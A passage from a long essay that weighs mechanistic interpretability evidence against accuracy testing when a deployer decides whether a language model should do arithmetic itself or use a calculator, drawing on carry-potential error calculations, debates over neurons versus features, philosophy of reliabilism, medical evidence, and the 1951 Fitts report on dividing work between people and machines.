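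On Qwen3-8B, Li and Li corrected 37 errors by adjusting only the scores that the model gave to the four actions, compared with 38 by intervening on its internals. The study is good evidence that these directions affect decisions about tools, but it does not show how the models make those decisions, and it gives a deployer little reason to prefer an internal correction to a simpler fix. The probe also stayed accurate at layers where the intervention had stopped working, so its accuracy was a poor guide to where intervening would help.

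### Assumptions behind causal claims

Every causal claim depends on assumptions about the intervention. When researchers copy an activation from one sum into another and the answer changes, they may conclude that the activation holds the carry. That conclusion assumes the copy transferred nothing else relevant and did not switch on a route the network normally leaves unused. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that the second assumption can fail. They changed activations along what seemed to be the direction for a known feature and got the expected effect, but a direction at right angles to it had the same effect.

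Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten well-known interpretability papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a good score on some test as if it established the cause, and three more partly did so. For example, a paper might report that a proposed circuit reproduces the model's answers and infer that the model uses that circuit.

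These counts are weak evidence about the field, because Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand. Two people also coded 30 papers for them and again found no dedicated section, but these coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where few papers in any field would list their assumptions. The argument does not depend on how common the omission is.

Their proposed standard comes from econometrics, where researchers routinely state what must be true for a correlation to be evidence of a cause. Researchers would say whether their claim is causal, explain their strategy, list their assumptions, test at least one, and say what follows if the assumptions fail. A deployer would then know what to check, although the claim could still be false. For instance, anyone who wants to build a carry detector on the results of Satariyan and colleagues would know to test the carry separately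 from the column's total.

### Several explanations for the same behavior

A network may also fit more than one procedure equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations of networks are identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that the data can determine them uniquely. It uses networks small enough to examine exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different procedures can produce this same result. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check for "the first without the second" or "the second without the first".

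The researchers looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that can do the task on their own. They found 85 that worked perfectly, and they could interpret each one as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each procedure predicts. Both procedures passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

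The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models do far more than four tasks, but they also have spare capacity. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that their circuits often contain backup paths for the same function. Nobody can enumerate all the circuits in a large model, so the scale of the problem there is unknown. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

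A common reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the model. For a delegation decision, rival explanations are a problem mainly when they disagree about untested cases the agent will meet. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, and all 45,543 explanations give the same answer on each, so picking the wrong one does no harm. But two accounts of addition could agree on every two-digit sum and disagree about ten-digit ones. If the agent will face long sums, the consultancy needs to know which account is right, and the most direct way to find out is to run the model on sums where the two accounts predict different answers.

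### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. A deployer who commissions a graph of another subtask will therefore probably not get a clear answer.

One reason is that the graphs take attention as given, so they do not show why the model fetched one piece of information rather than another. This is a serious gap for the invoice agent, which could multiply correctly and still take the hours from the wrong line of the timesheet. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the explanation to the graph.

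These graphs also leave out inactive features. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making them, computes effects only for features with nonzero activation, so a graph can omit a feature whose inactivity affects the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default and which familiar names switch off. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features are off, but a graph of active features would not include them. Anyone studying abstention would have to compare the graph with one for an unfamiliar name, where the features are active.

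Each graph also covers only one prompt. The Anthropic team could check its addition features against every two-digit sum, but few subtasks have such a small and regular set of inputs. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can usually understand a graph within one or two hours and needs more time for follow-up tests. Checking thousands of varied invoices this way would therefore be impractical.

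Some of the follow-up tests are also weaker than they seem. The team's interventions hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, and before that layer some of the effects are guaranteed to match the graph. Only later effects, above all the model's output, can contradict it. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence that nothing was wrong. A worrying graph can therefore give a deployer a reason to restrict a model, but the lack of one is a poor reason to lift a restriction.

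### Neurons or features

Researchers also disagree about what the parts of a procedure are. The features that the Anthropic team used in place of neurons depend on the separate network that extracts them. Leask and colleagues, cited by Lin and Liu, trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were absent from a smaller one.

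In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the exact figure depends on what counts as one job, but reports similar results for much larger open models, including Kimi K3.

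Two related studies provide firmer measurements. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert neurons, only some of which are in use at a time, raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the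 fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

A model can be hard to understand even when each of its neurons is clear, because a procedure with many parts is hard to describe. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token, or piece of text, to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Across 23 open models, larger ones usually needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. A narrow task can need far fewer neurons, as with the 28 that do much of the adding in Llama-3.1-8B.

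The dispute has little effect on alarms, because a probe can use any activations that predict errors. It matters more for claims about the model's procedure. An account based on neurons needs no substitute network, which removes one source of error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons allow descriptions as compact as those based on autoencoder features. If neurons and features gave the same account of how a model does a subtask, that would be good evidence that the account does not depend on the choice of unit.

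### Access and updates

Deployers of closed models cannot run any of these tests, because they see only text. Outsiders can run them on open models, but have mostly done so on small ones. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The neuron studies have covered larger open models, but *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same techniques work on their unpublished designs.

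The consultancy could ask the developer for evidence about its particular subtask, or use an open model. It could also use mechanistic evidence to choose test cases for a closed model, such as many sums whose carry potential is close to a whole number. The results would still be ordinary accuracy figures.

Any finding is also about a particular set of weights, and developers regularly replace their models. Some findings may still hold after a small update. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares open models before and after fine-tuning, a short round of further training, and the results suggest that fine-tuning reuses what neurons already did. It also found that most methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous facts seem to hide the facts without removing them, so a model's answers can change a great deal while much of its internal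 method stays the same. It is harder to predict whether a finding will hold for a newly trained model. For example, Gemma 4 12B seems to rely on waves for addition much less than Llama-3.1-8B does.

A deployer that relies on mechanistic evidence should record which model version was tested and keep the test inputs, so that whoever has access can repeat the tests after an update. If the evidence was the reason for letting the model do a subtask without a tool, it is safer to require the tool again after the update until someone has repeated them.

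## Why method can matter when accuracy is already known

Suppose the consultancy has a well-supported account of how its model does arithmetic, and also knows the model's accuracy on a large test. The account is useful only if it predicts future mistakes better than the accuracy figure does. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Accuracy is an average over the inputs in the test.
2. The inputs in deployment differ from the inputs in the test.
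3. A model's method determines where its errors fall.
4. So knowing the method improves predictions of failure beyond what the average gives.

The first three statements all have exceptions, and the exceptions determine when the firm can ignore the method.

### Averages and new inputs

A test usually mixes several kinds of problem. If *w*ₖ is the share of kind *k* in the test and *a*ₖ is the model's accuracy on that kind, then

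test accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

If a model is more accurate on some kinds of problem than on others, its overall accuracy depends on how often each kind comes up, and that can change in deployment. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of short sums right and 80% of long ones. It scores 97.9% on a test where one sum in ten is long, but about 90% in a firm where half the sums are long.

An average also depends on what the tester counts. On Wen and colleagues' three-number additions, Qwen3-4B got 86% of the digits right and Gemma-3-4B got 73%. Yet Gemma got 32% of the complete sums right and Qwen got 28%, because Gemma's wrong digits were concentrated in fewer sums. The four-point gap could be due to chance, but anyone who had seen only the digit scores would have expected Qwen to be well ahead.

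Medicine shows how much a change of inputs can matter. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, report that clinical trials sometimes exclude up to 90% of potentially eligible patients. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed a significant number of elderly patients when doctors prescribed it routinely.

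Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe a harder version of the problem in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. A doctor asks a model that scored 95% on a diagnostic benchmark to diagnose a puzzling case. The doctor would like to know the model's record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which is what the doctor is asking the model to identify.

The consultancy is in an easier position because it can test the model on last year's invoices. If this year's are similar, the model's average accuracy is a good guide to how many totals will be wrong, but it doesn't show which ones to check. A firm that wants to send only its risky sums to a calculator therefore needs to know which sums the model is likely to get wrong, even if its inputs never change.

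### How finely to describe a method

A model's computation produces all its answers, right or wrong, so in one sense its method determines its errors. But a complete record of that computation can't help predict errors on new sums, because getting the record for a new sum requires running the model on it. A useful description has to cover many sums at once, and there are many ways to group them.

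Philosophers know this as the generality problem. It arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and sees that there is a maple tree nearby. This event happens only once, so it has no reliability of its own. Only a type of process can be reliable, and the event belongs to many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of recognizing a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. Because the window glass is solid, it is also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable.

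Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 also fits several descriptions. It is a case of answering an arithmetic question, of combining a rough total with an exact last digit, and of going through one particular series of activations that ends in 95. Conee and Feldman's objection to very narrow types applies to the last description. Because 36 + 59 = 95 is a necessary truth, a process type that always ends in it is perfectly reliable, however foolish its steps, and even a lucky guess would count as perfectly reliable if it were described narrowly enough.

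Science doesn't settle which description to use. In physics, a pot of water boiling at sea level can be accurately described as water boiling at sea-level pressure, as water boiling, or as a liquid boiling. Conee and Feldman argue that psychology likewise offers many accurate descriptions of how someone forms a belief.

Another of their examples shows how a badly chosen description can hide a difference in method. Smith and Jones both identify an elm from the tiny notches around the edge of a leaf. Smith knows what elm leaves look like. Jones has decided for no reason that nine is the magic number for elms, and identifies the leaf by counting the notches, dividing by six and getting nine. If the notches occur only on elms, the two will always agree about trees with that leaf. The difference shows only under a broader description that includes how Jones would use this numerology to classify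 other trees.

Bishop argues that some version of the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification. Conee disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013). According to PhilArchive's summary of the debate, whether any proposed solution works is still an open question.

A deployer can manage without a solution. Conee and Feldman require a general rule that picks the right type for every belief, but the consultancy only has to predict errors in its own invoices. It can try several descriptions and keep the one that best predicts errors on sums it has set aside. It has to make the same kind of choice with test scores, since "accuracy on arithmetic" is a broader description than "accuracy on sums of three prices".

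How widely a finding about a model's method applies depends partly on what the method contains. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to suggest another symptom to ask a pregnant patient about. The attribution graph ran from the patient's symptoms through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, to visual disturbances, another sign of it. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. This supports some trust in the model's answers about preeclampsia, but the connections are specific to that condition and can't be used to predict how the model would diagnose malaria. The addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B supports a broader prediction because the model uses it for ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

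Some failures have causes outside the mechanism being studied. Howick and colleagues describe a nutrition program that sharply reduced severe malnutrition among children in Tamil Nadu. A similar program in Bangladesh had little effect, although the children's bodies presumably worked the same way. Families in Bangladesh often gave the extra food to others in the household, and many of the mothers the program was meant to educate did not decide what their children ate. Similarly, an agent that adds perfectly can produce wrong invoices if the timesheets are set up badly.

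### A worked example with carries

Wen and colleagues think Qwen3-4B estimates a quantity called carry potential when it carries. We can use this quantity to calculate how much knowing a model's method can add to knowing its average accuracy. Suppose a model estimates carry potential with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.05. This matches the fit for Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers, but that model got about 14% of its digits wrong, so the results below are not a forecast of its accuracy.

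Suppose also that the fractional part of the potential, δ, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is realistic for random numbers. The digits to the right of a column form a random decimal for each number, such as 0.4729. The potential is the sum of these decimals, and the fractional part of such a sum is evenly spread.

The average error per digit is then the noise formula averaged over all values of δ:

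average error = ∫₀¹ [*Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)] dδ

The two terms contribute equally, by symmetry. Substituting *z* = δ/σ turns the average into 2σ times the area under *Q*(*z*). The area from zero to infinity is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and the part beyond *z* = 20 is negligible, so

average error ≈ 2 × 0.05 × 0.399 ≈ 0.040, or 4%

Now take only the cases within 0.1 of a threshold, where δ is below 0.1 or above 0.9. They make up 20% of all cases. A distance of 0.1 is two standard deviations, so their share of the errors is the area under *Q* from 0 to 2 divided by the whole area. With φ for the normal density, integration by parts gives

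∫₀² *Q*(*z*) d*z* = 2*Q*(2) + φ(0) − φ(2) ≈ 0.046 + 0.399 − 0.054 ≈ 0.390

In 1,000 digits, the model would make about 40 errors. About 39 of them, or 98%, would be in the 200 digits near a threshold, and 1 would be in the other 800. The error rate is 19.5% near a threshold and 0.1% elsewhere, so the 4% average describes neither group well.

The calculation also shows that average accuracy can mislead when the inputs change. Suppose a shop's prices all end in .99. In 11.99 + 22.99 + 31.99, the carry potential for the digit before the decimal point is 2.97, just below 3. At the assumed noise level, the model gets that digit wrong 27% of the time, writing 67.97 instead of 66.97. If the prices all end in .50 instead, the potential for the same digit is 1.50, ten standard deviations from either threshold, and such errors almost never happen. Someone who knew only the average from a test on random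 prices would expect a 4% error rate in both cases.

The advantage shrinks as the noise grows. The last two rows give the results of the same calculation at the noise levels that Wen and colleagues fitted to sums of four and five numbers.

| Assumed noise | Average error | Error within 0.1 of a threshold | Error elsewhere | Share of errors within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 19.5% | 0.1% | 98% |
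| 0.12 | 9.6% | 34.3% | 3.4% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 19.9% | 42.1% | 14.4% | 42% |

Sending the risky fifth of cases to a calculator would remove nearly all the errors at the lowest noise level but fewer than half at the highest, where it makes sense to send every case. Real errors are also less regular than the formula predicts. Wen and colleagues found that a minority of Qwen3-4B's errors did not come from carrying and followed no single pattern, and that the first and last digits of its answers had different error curves from the digits between them.

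### Sorting the test results instead

A tester could have found all of this without looking inside the model. Carry potential depends only on the digits in the problem, so anyone with 1,000 marked answers could sort them by carry potential and see that 39 of the 40 errors fall into one group. Dividing a test into groups and reporting the accuracy of each is called stratified testing. If stratified testing gives the same prediction, the consultancy has no reason to pay for research on the network's internals.

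The objection is correct about how a deployer would use the finding. Once someone has published the formula, a firm with a closed model can apply it to its own sums, and the harness can calculate the potential before the model answers.

But the tester first has to know what to sort by. Sorting by the carry itself, the obvious choice for anyone who learned column addition, would show little. In sums of three random numbers, the formula gives an error rate of about 3% when the carry is 1 and 6% when it is 0 or 2, compared with 0.1% and 19.5% for the two groups based on carry potential. The tester could then try the size of the total, the number of carries or repeated digits. With only 40 errors, some of these groupings will seem to matter by chance, since about one in twenty irrelevant groupings passes the usual test of significance. The tester can narrow the search before looking at the errors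 by drawing a hypothesis from the model's method, and can then confirm it on a fresh set of sums.

This reply shows that mechanistic evidence is a good source of hypotheses, but not the only one. A mathematician might have guessed that near-carries are difficult, and Bolton and colleagues found the odd-even pattern in multiplication errors from outputs alone. A hypothesis about method can also be wrong for a new subtask, as the noise formula was for Qwen3.5-2B's multiplications.

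Ordinary stratified testing is enough when the tester knows which properties of the input matter, can read them off the input, and has plenty of cases from every group that will occur in deployment. For sums of two whole numbers below 100, the tester can run all 10,000. For larger sets, if a model makes no errors in *n* random cases, the tester can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and showing it for each of 20 groups takes about 60,000. That is easy for sums, which a computer can mark, but expensive for diagnoses that doctors have to review.

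The consultancy's two models each get 99 totals out of 100 right, one by a general procedure and the other by rough estimates and remembered fragments. This difference in method is a reason to test both on sums unlike those in the first test, such as longer ones or ones with unusual amounts. If their scores diverge, the firm should give the weaker model a calculator. If their scores stay equal on every kind of sum the firm's invoices could contain, the difference in method gives the firm little reason to treat them differently.

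### High accuracy from a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the standard example of a fragile method that produces a good score. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not everywhere else. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the data, certain actors' names tended to appear in positive reviews and others in negative ones. The model classified reviews reliably, but parts of its attention mechanism used the actor's name to push the classification one way before the model had fully processed the review. When the researchers swapped the name for one associated with the opposite classification, the result often flipped.

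A test drawn from the same collection of reviews has the same pattern of names, so a model that uses the shortcut scores well on it. More reviews from that collection would make the score more precise without exposing the problem. Stratified testing could expose it, but only if the tester thought to sort by actor and had enough reviews in which the name and the verdict disagreed. The mechanistic analysis showed what to change in the reviews, and an ordinary test on the changed reviews confirmed the problem.

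Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia had rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction matched the records because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The network was highly accurate on past records, but anyone who knew how it treated asthma could have predicted which patients it would fail.

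### Mechanism and accuracy in medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London drew a different lesson from the pneumonia network. London argues that its scores correctly estimated how likely patients were to die under the usual care, which was what the data could show. Using the scores to decide who needed care would be a different task, and nobody had tested the network on it. On this view, the remedy is to check a system's accuracy carefully for each use and restrict it to the uses that pass.

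London argues more broadly that doctors have always relied on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium affects mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, preferring an explainable model to a more accurate one puts patients at risk for no clear benefit.

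This is a strong argument against giving up accuracy for an explanation. It is weaker against studying the model one already has, which costs money but does not reduce accuracy. It is also weaker for arithmetic than for medicine, because the theory of addition is complete and anyone can calculate exactly where a proposed method should fail. Even in medicine, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an approximate account of a model's reasoning can make doctors and AI more accurate as a team.

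A related dispute is about what evidence is needed to establish that a treatment works. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that causal claims in the health sciences rest on evidence of both a mechanism and a correlation. Howick replies in *Exposing the Vanities-and a Qualified Defense-of Mechanistic Reasoning* that reasoning from mechanisms is unnecessary where good controlled studies exist. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds Russo and Williamson's thesis ambiguous, partly because it doesn't specify how much evidence of a mechanism is needed, and accepts only its weaker versions.

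One trial shows why the critics are wary. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors expected certain drugs that suppress them to save lives. Howick and colleagues describe the trial, which randomly assigned 1,827 patients to one of these drugs or a placebo. Ten months later the researchers stopped giving the drugs, because 4.5% of the patients on two of them had died of heart rhythm problems or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on the placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but they also had effects that doctors had not accounted for.

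Testing the model on a large random sample of the consultancy's own invoices is like running a good drug trial on the patients who will take the drug. If the model does well, the firm doesn't also need to know how it produces its answers. The case for mechanistic evidence is strongest when the firm has to extrapolate to inputs it cannot yet sample.

Extrapolating from a mechanism runs into a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel named the extrapolator's circle. Suppose researchers know how a model adds two-digit numbers and want to predict how well it will add ten-digit ones. They must first know that it uses the same method on the longer numbers. To learn that, they have to study it on those numbers, when they could simply have measured its accuracy on them. Steel proposes comparing only the stages most likely to differ. For longer sums, that would be the carry, because each column has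 more digits to its right. Howick and colleagues doubt that this is reliable, because researchers often miss a relevant part of the mechanism, but they accept that it can help once researchers have dealt with such problems.

### Unfamiliar methods and sound ones that fail

Someone who learns that a model adds by combining a rough estimate with a last digit may conclude that it can't be trusted to add. Queloz and Beckmann call this inference the heuristic exclusion fallacy. Haiku's two paths together give the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five. If the estimate for 36 + 59 had been 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the model would probably have been wrong. So the consultancy should ask how often the estimate is off by five or more, not whether the method resembles the one taught in school.

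The opposite mistake is to trust a model because it contains something that looks like the right method. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a small transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but did much worse when the researchers repeatedly forced the taxi off its route. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was very far from having learned the real street map, but Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map in its activations. On detours and unusually long journeys, the network represented the taxi's position on that map too weakly, and sometimes represented a wrong intersection more strongly. An engineer who had checked only the map would have wrongly expected good directions on these journeys.

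A model can also have a sound method and still answer using a worse one. Language models can contain a circuit that evaluates an argument by its logical form, while other parts of the network respond to whether its statements sound true. Researchers found that when a valid argument has absurd premises, these other parts can outweigh the logical circuit.

For reasons like these, Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case only if its answer comes from what they call sound circuitry, meaning internal structure that matches the relevant structure of the subject. The model must have this circuitry, the case must activate it, the network must apply it correctly, and it must control the output. Meeting these conditions gives a reason to trust the model within a stated range of cases, though further evidence can override that reason. A deployer can use the conditions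 without deciding whether machines understand anything. Showing that a model has an addition circuit meets only the first condition, so the consultancy would still need to find out whether its invoices activate the circuit and whether the circuit determines the totals. Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from relatively small models, although they report that developers increasingly include evidence of this kind in their documentation for new models.

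The circuit that researchers find is also not necessarily the only good one. Queloz and Beckmann also describe work by Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a given task alone, each time discouraging the search from reusing connections it had already found. They found several sufficient circuits with little overlap. An alarm that went off whenever the invoice agent did not use its known addition circuit could therefore flag many correct totals, so the consultancy would have to check the alarm's warnings against actual errors before acting on them.

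## Dividing work between people and machines, and between models and tools

The consultancy's choice between letting its model multiply and giving it a calculator resembles the one planners of American air traffic control faced around 1950, when they had to divide work between people and machines. Their attempt became the starting point for research on function allocation. It also drew decades of criticism, which is useful to anyone listing what models do better than tools.

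### The Fitts report

The Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning new equipment for the country's airways, funded ten psychologists to propose a long-term research program. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), was edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University and treated safety and efficiency as the two aims of traffic control. The report described four possible systems, ranging from full automation to people making the decisions with the help of better displays and computers. To help planners choose, it listed eleven abilities in which either people or the machines of the day seemed superior.

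| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
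| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The psychologists supported the list with research on how people perceive, remember and react. In one flight study, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start correcting the aircraft. Other research suggested that people have trouble clearing their short-term memory for the next job and can work on only one problem at a time when the problem takes their full attention.

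Findings like these show how people do a task as well as how often they succeed. Someone who knows that attention is limited in this way can predict, before a display is built, that people will have trouble with it if it demands two decisions at once. A deployer would want mechanistic evidence to support the same kind of prediction about a model.

Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build, and that some of their general statements about people were little better than informed opinion. Their list did not compare cost, training or maintenance, but they said planners had to consider them. They also noted that automatic equipment does not remove every source of human error, because people still have to maintain and calibrate it.

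Their strongest warning was against having people monitor machines. People become bored and inattentive during long periods with little to do, and nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic. Fitts and colleagues therefore recommended that machines, as a rule, monitor people. They also warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand.

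Later writers have sometimes blamed the report for views it opposed. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) attributes to Fitts the complaint that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". The sentence comes from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook by Dupin. Morris Viteles quoted it in the report's foreword as an example of an outlook that psychologists were abandoning in favor of adapting machines to people.

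### Four stages of automation

The Fitts list assigns each function entirely to either people or machines. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a finer division into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

For the invoice agent, finding the hours and the agreed rate is acquisition, and multiplying them is analysis. Choosing which tax rate applies is a decision, and sending the invoice is an action. A search engine helps with acquisition, a calculator takes over only part of the analysis, and an email program carries out the action. Separating the stages helps a deployer see how much of a subtask a tool leaves to the model.

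Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) point out in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that generative AI can perform all four stages at once. They add that the classic findings about automation come from trained operators working in limited domains. Nobody yet knows whether those findings hold for untrained people who use a chatbot for anything they like. The findings also may not apply to dividing work between models and tools, since neither is a person.

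### Comparable or complementary

Jordan, an early critic, objected in 1963 to comparing people with machines at all. The comparison requires engineers to describe both in the same terms, such as speed, force and error rate. But if a person's work fits such a description, a machine can replace the person, so the comparison tends to remove people from the design. Jordan accepted the facts in the lists but thought they led designers to the wrong question. Because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible, Jordan thought the two should complement each other.

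De Winter and Dodou, who defended the Fitts list in 2014, reply that it already includes human abilities, such as judgment, that nobody could describe in mechanical terms. They also argue that theories of complementarity are hard to test and don't help a designer decide whether to automate a particular function. The second argument is better, because a designer who agrees with Jordan still has to decide whether a pilot or an autopilot should land the plane.

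Jordan's objection is weaker when comparing a model with a calculator. Both are programs, and an engineer can give both 37 × 86.50 and score their answers on the same scale. Describing the model in mechanical terms leaves out nothing the consultancy needs to know about its arithmetic.

The model and the calculator still complement each other, though, because the calculator can replace only one step of the model's work. It can't find the hours on a timesheet or work out which rate the client agreed to. The consultancy should therefore compare the model working alone with the model using a calculator. Testing the model against the calculator would always favor the calculator, and would miss any mistakes the model makes while using it.

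### The paradox of 1962

In 1962, Fitts pointed out another difficulty. If psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they should be able to express that understanding as a mathematical model. Engineers could then build a device or write a program that performs the function in the same way, or better. On this view, a function is left to people only because nobody understands it well enough yet. By this time Fitts regretted having made a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

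De Winter and Dodou consider the paradox fallacious because the 1951 list includes human abilities that resist mechanical description. But Fitts could answer that these abilities resist it only for now. Inductive reasoning was one of the report's main examples, and de Winter and Dodou themselves note that machine learning has since given computers a form of it.

If researchers worked out exactly how a model does a subtask, their findings would favor delegating it to a tool whether or not the model's method was sound. If the method was unsound, the deployer would want a tool instead. If it was sound, researchers could often write it as an ordinary program, which would probably take less computing power and be easier to check, and the deployer could use that program as the tool.

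This suggests that mechanistic evidence will be most complete for the subtasks that deployers least need it for, such as addition, which every computer can already do perfectly.

But a deployer can benefit from even a limited understanding of a model's method. Nobody could rebuild Qwen3-4B's adder from Wen and colleagues' noise formula, but the formula still identifies sums the model is at risk of getting wrong. A method may also be well understood but have too many parts to be worth writing out as a program.

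Engineers can also build a good tool without knowing anything about the model's method. They built calculators from the theory of arithmetic, long before language models existed. A deployer therefore doesn't need to wait for a mechanistic account of the model before giving it a tool. Mechanistic evidence may be more valuable for subtasks that no existing program fully handles, such as deciding which tax rate applies to an unusual service, because the deployer has to rely on the model for at least part of the work and wants to know when it will fail.

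### Moving one function changes the others

The most influential criticism of the Fitts list is that it assumes a machine can take over one function and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods (2002) make the criticism in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title uses a nickname for the list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that in practice automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, and that lists of strengths cannot show designers how to coordinate people with automation.

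Hollnagel and Dekker write that for the assumption to hold, the parts of the system must not interact or wear out appreciably. They describe a study by Cook and Woods of anesthesia teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams needed a display that the equipment did not show by default. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labeled the channels, set the sensors to zero and arranged the screen. Staff came to call this display the "normal" screen, although technicians had to set it up again each time.

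Lintern's *Work-focused analysis and design* reviews proposals to abandon basic ideas in the field, including function allocation. Lintern accepts that the criticisms have merit but thinks the proposed solutions could cripple the discipline if many people adopted them. De Winter and Dodou add that the 1951 report anticipated some of the problems, including lost skills and the difficulty of taking over from a failed machine.

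A more constructive response is to include the new work in the allocation. The review *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* distinguishes taskwork, the work needed to meet the team's goals, from teamwork, the coordination needed because the taskwork is divided. Each team member must be able to perform each function it is assigned, and to perform all of them together, including the teamwork.

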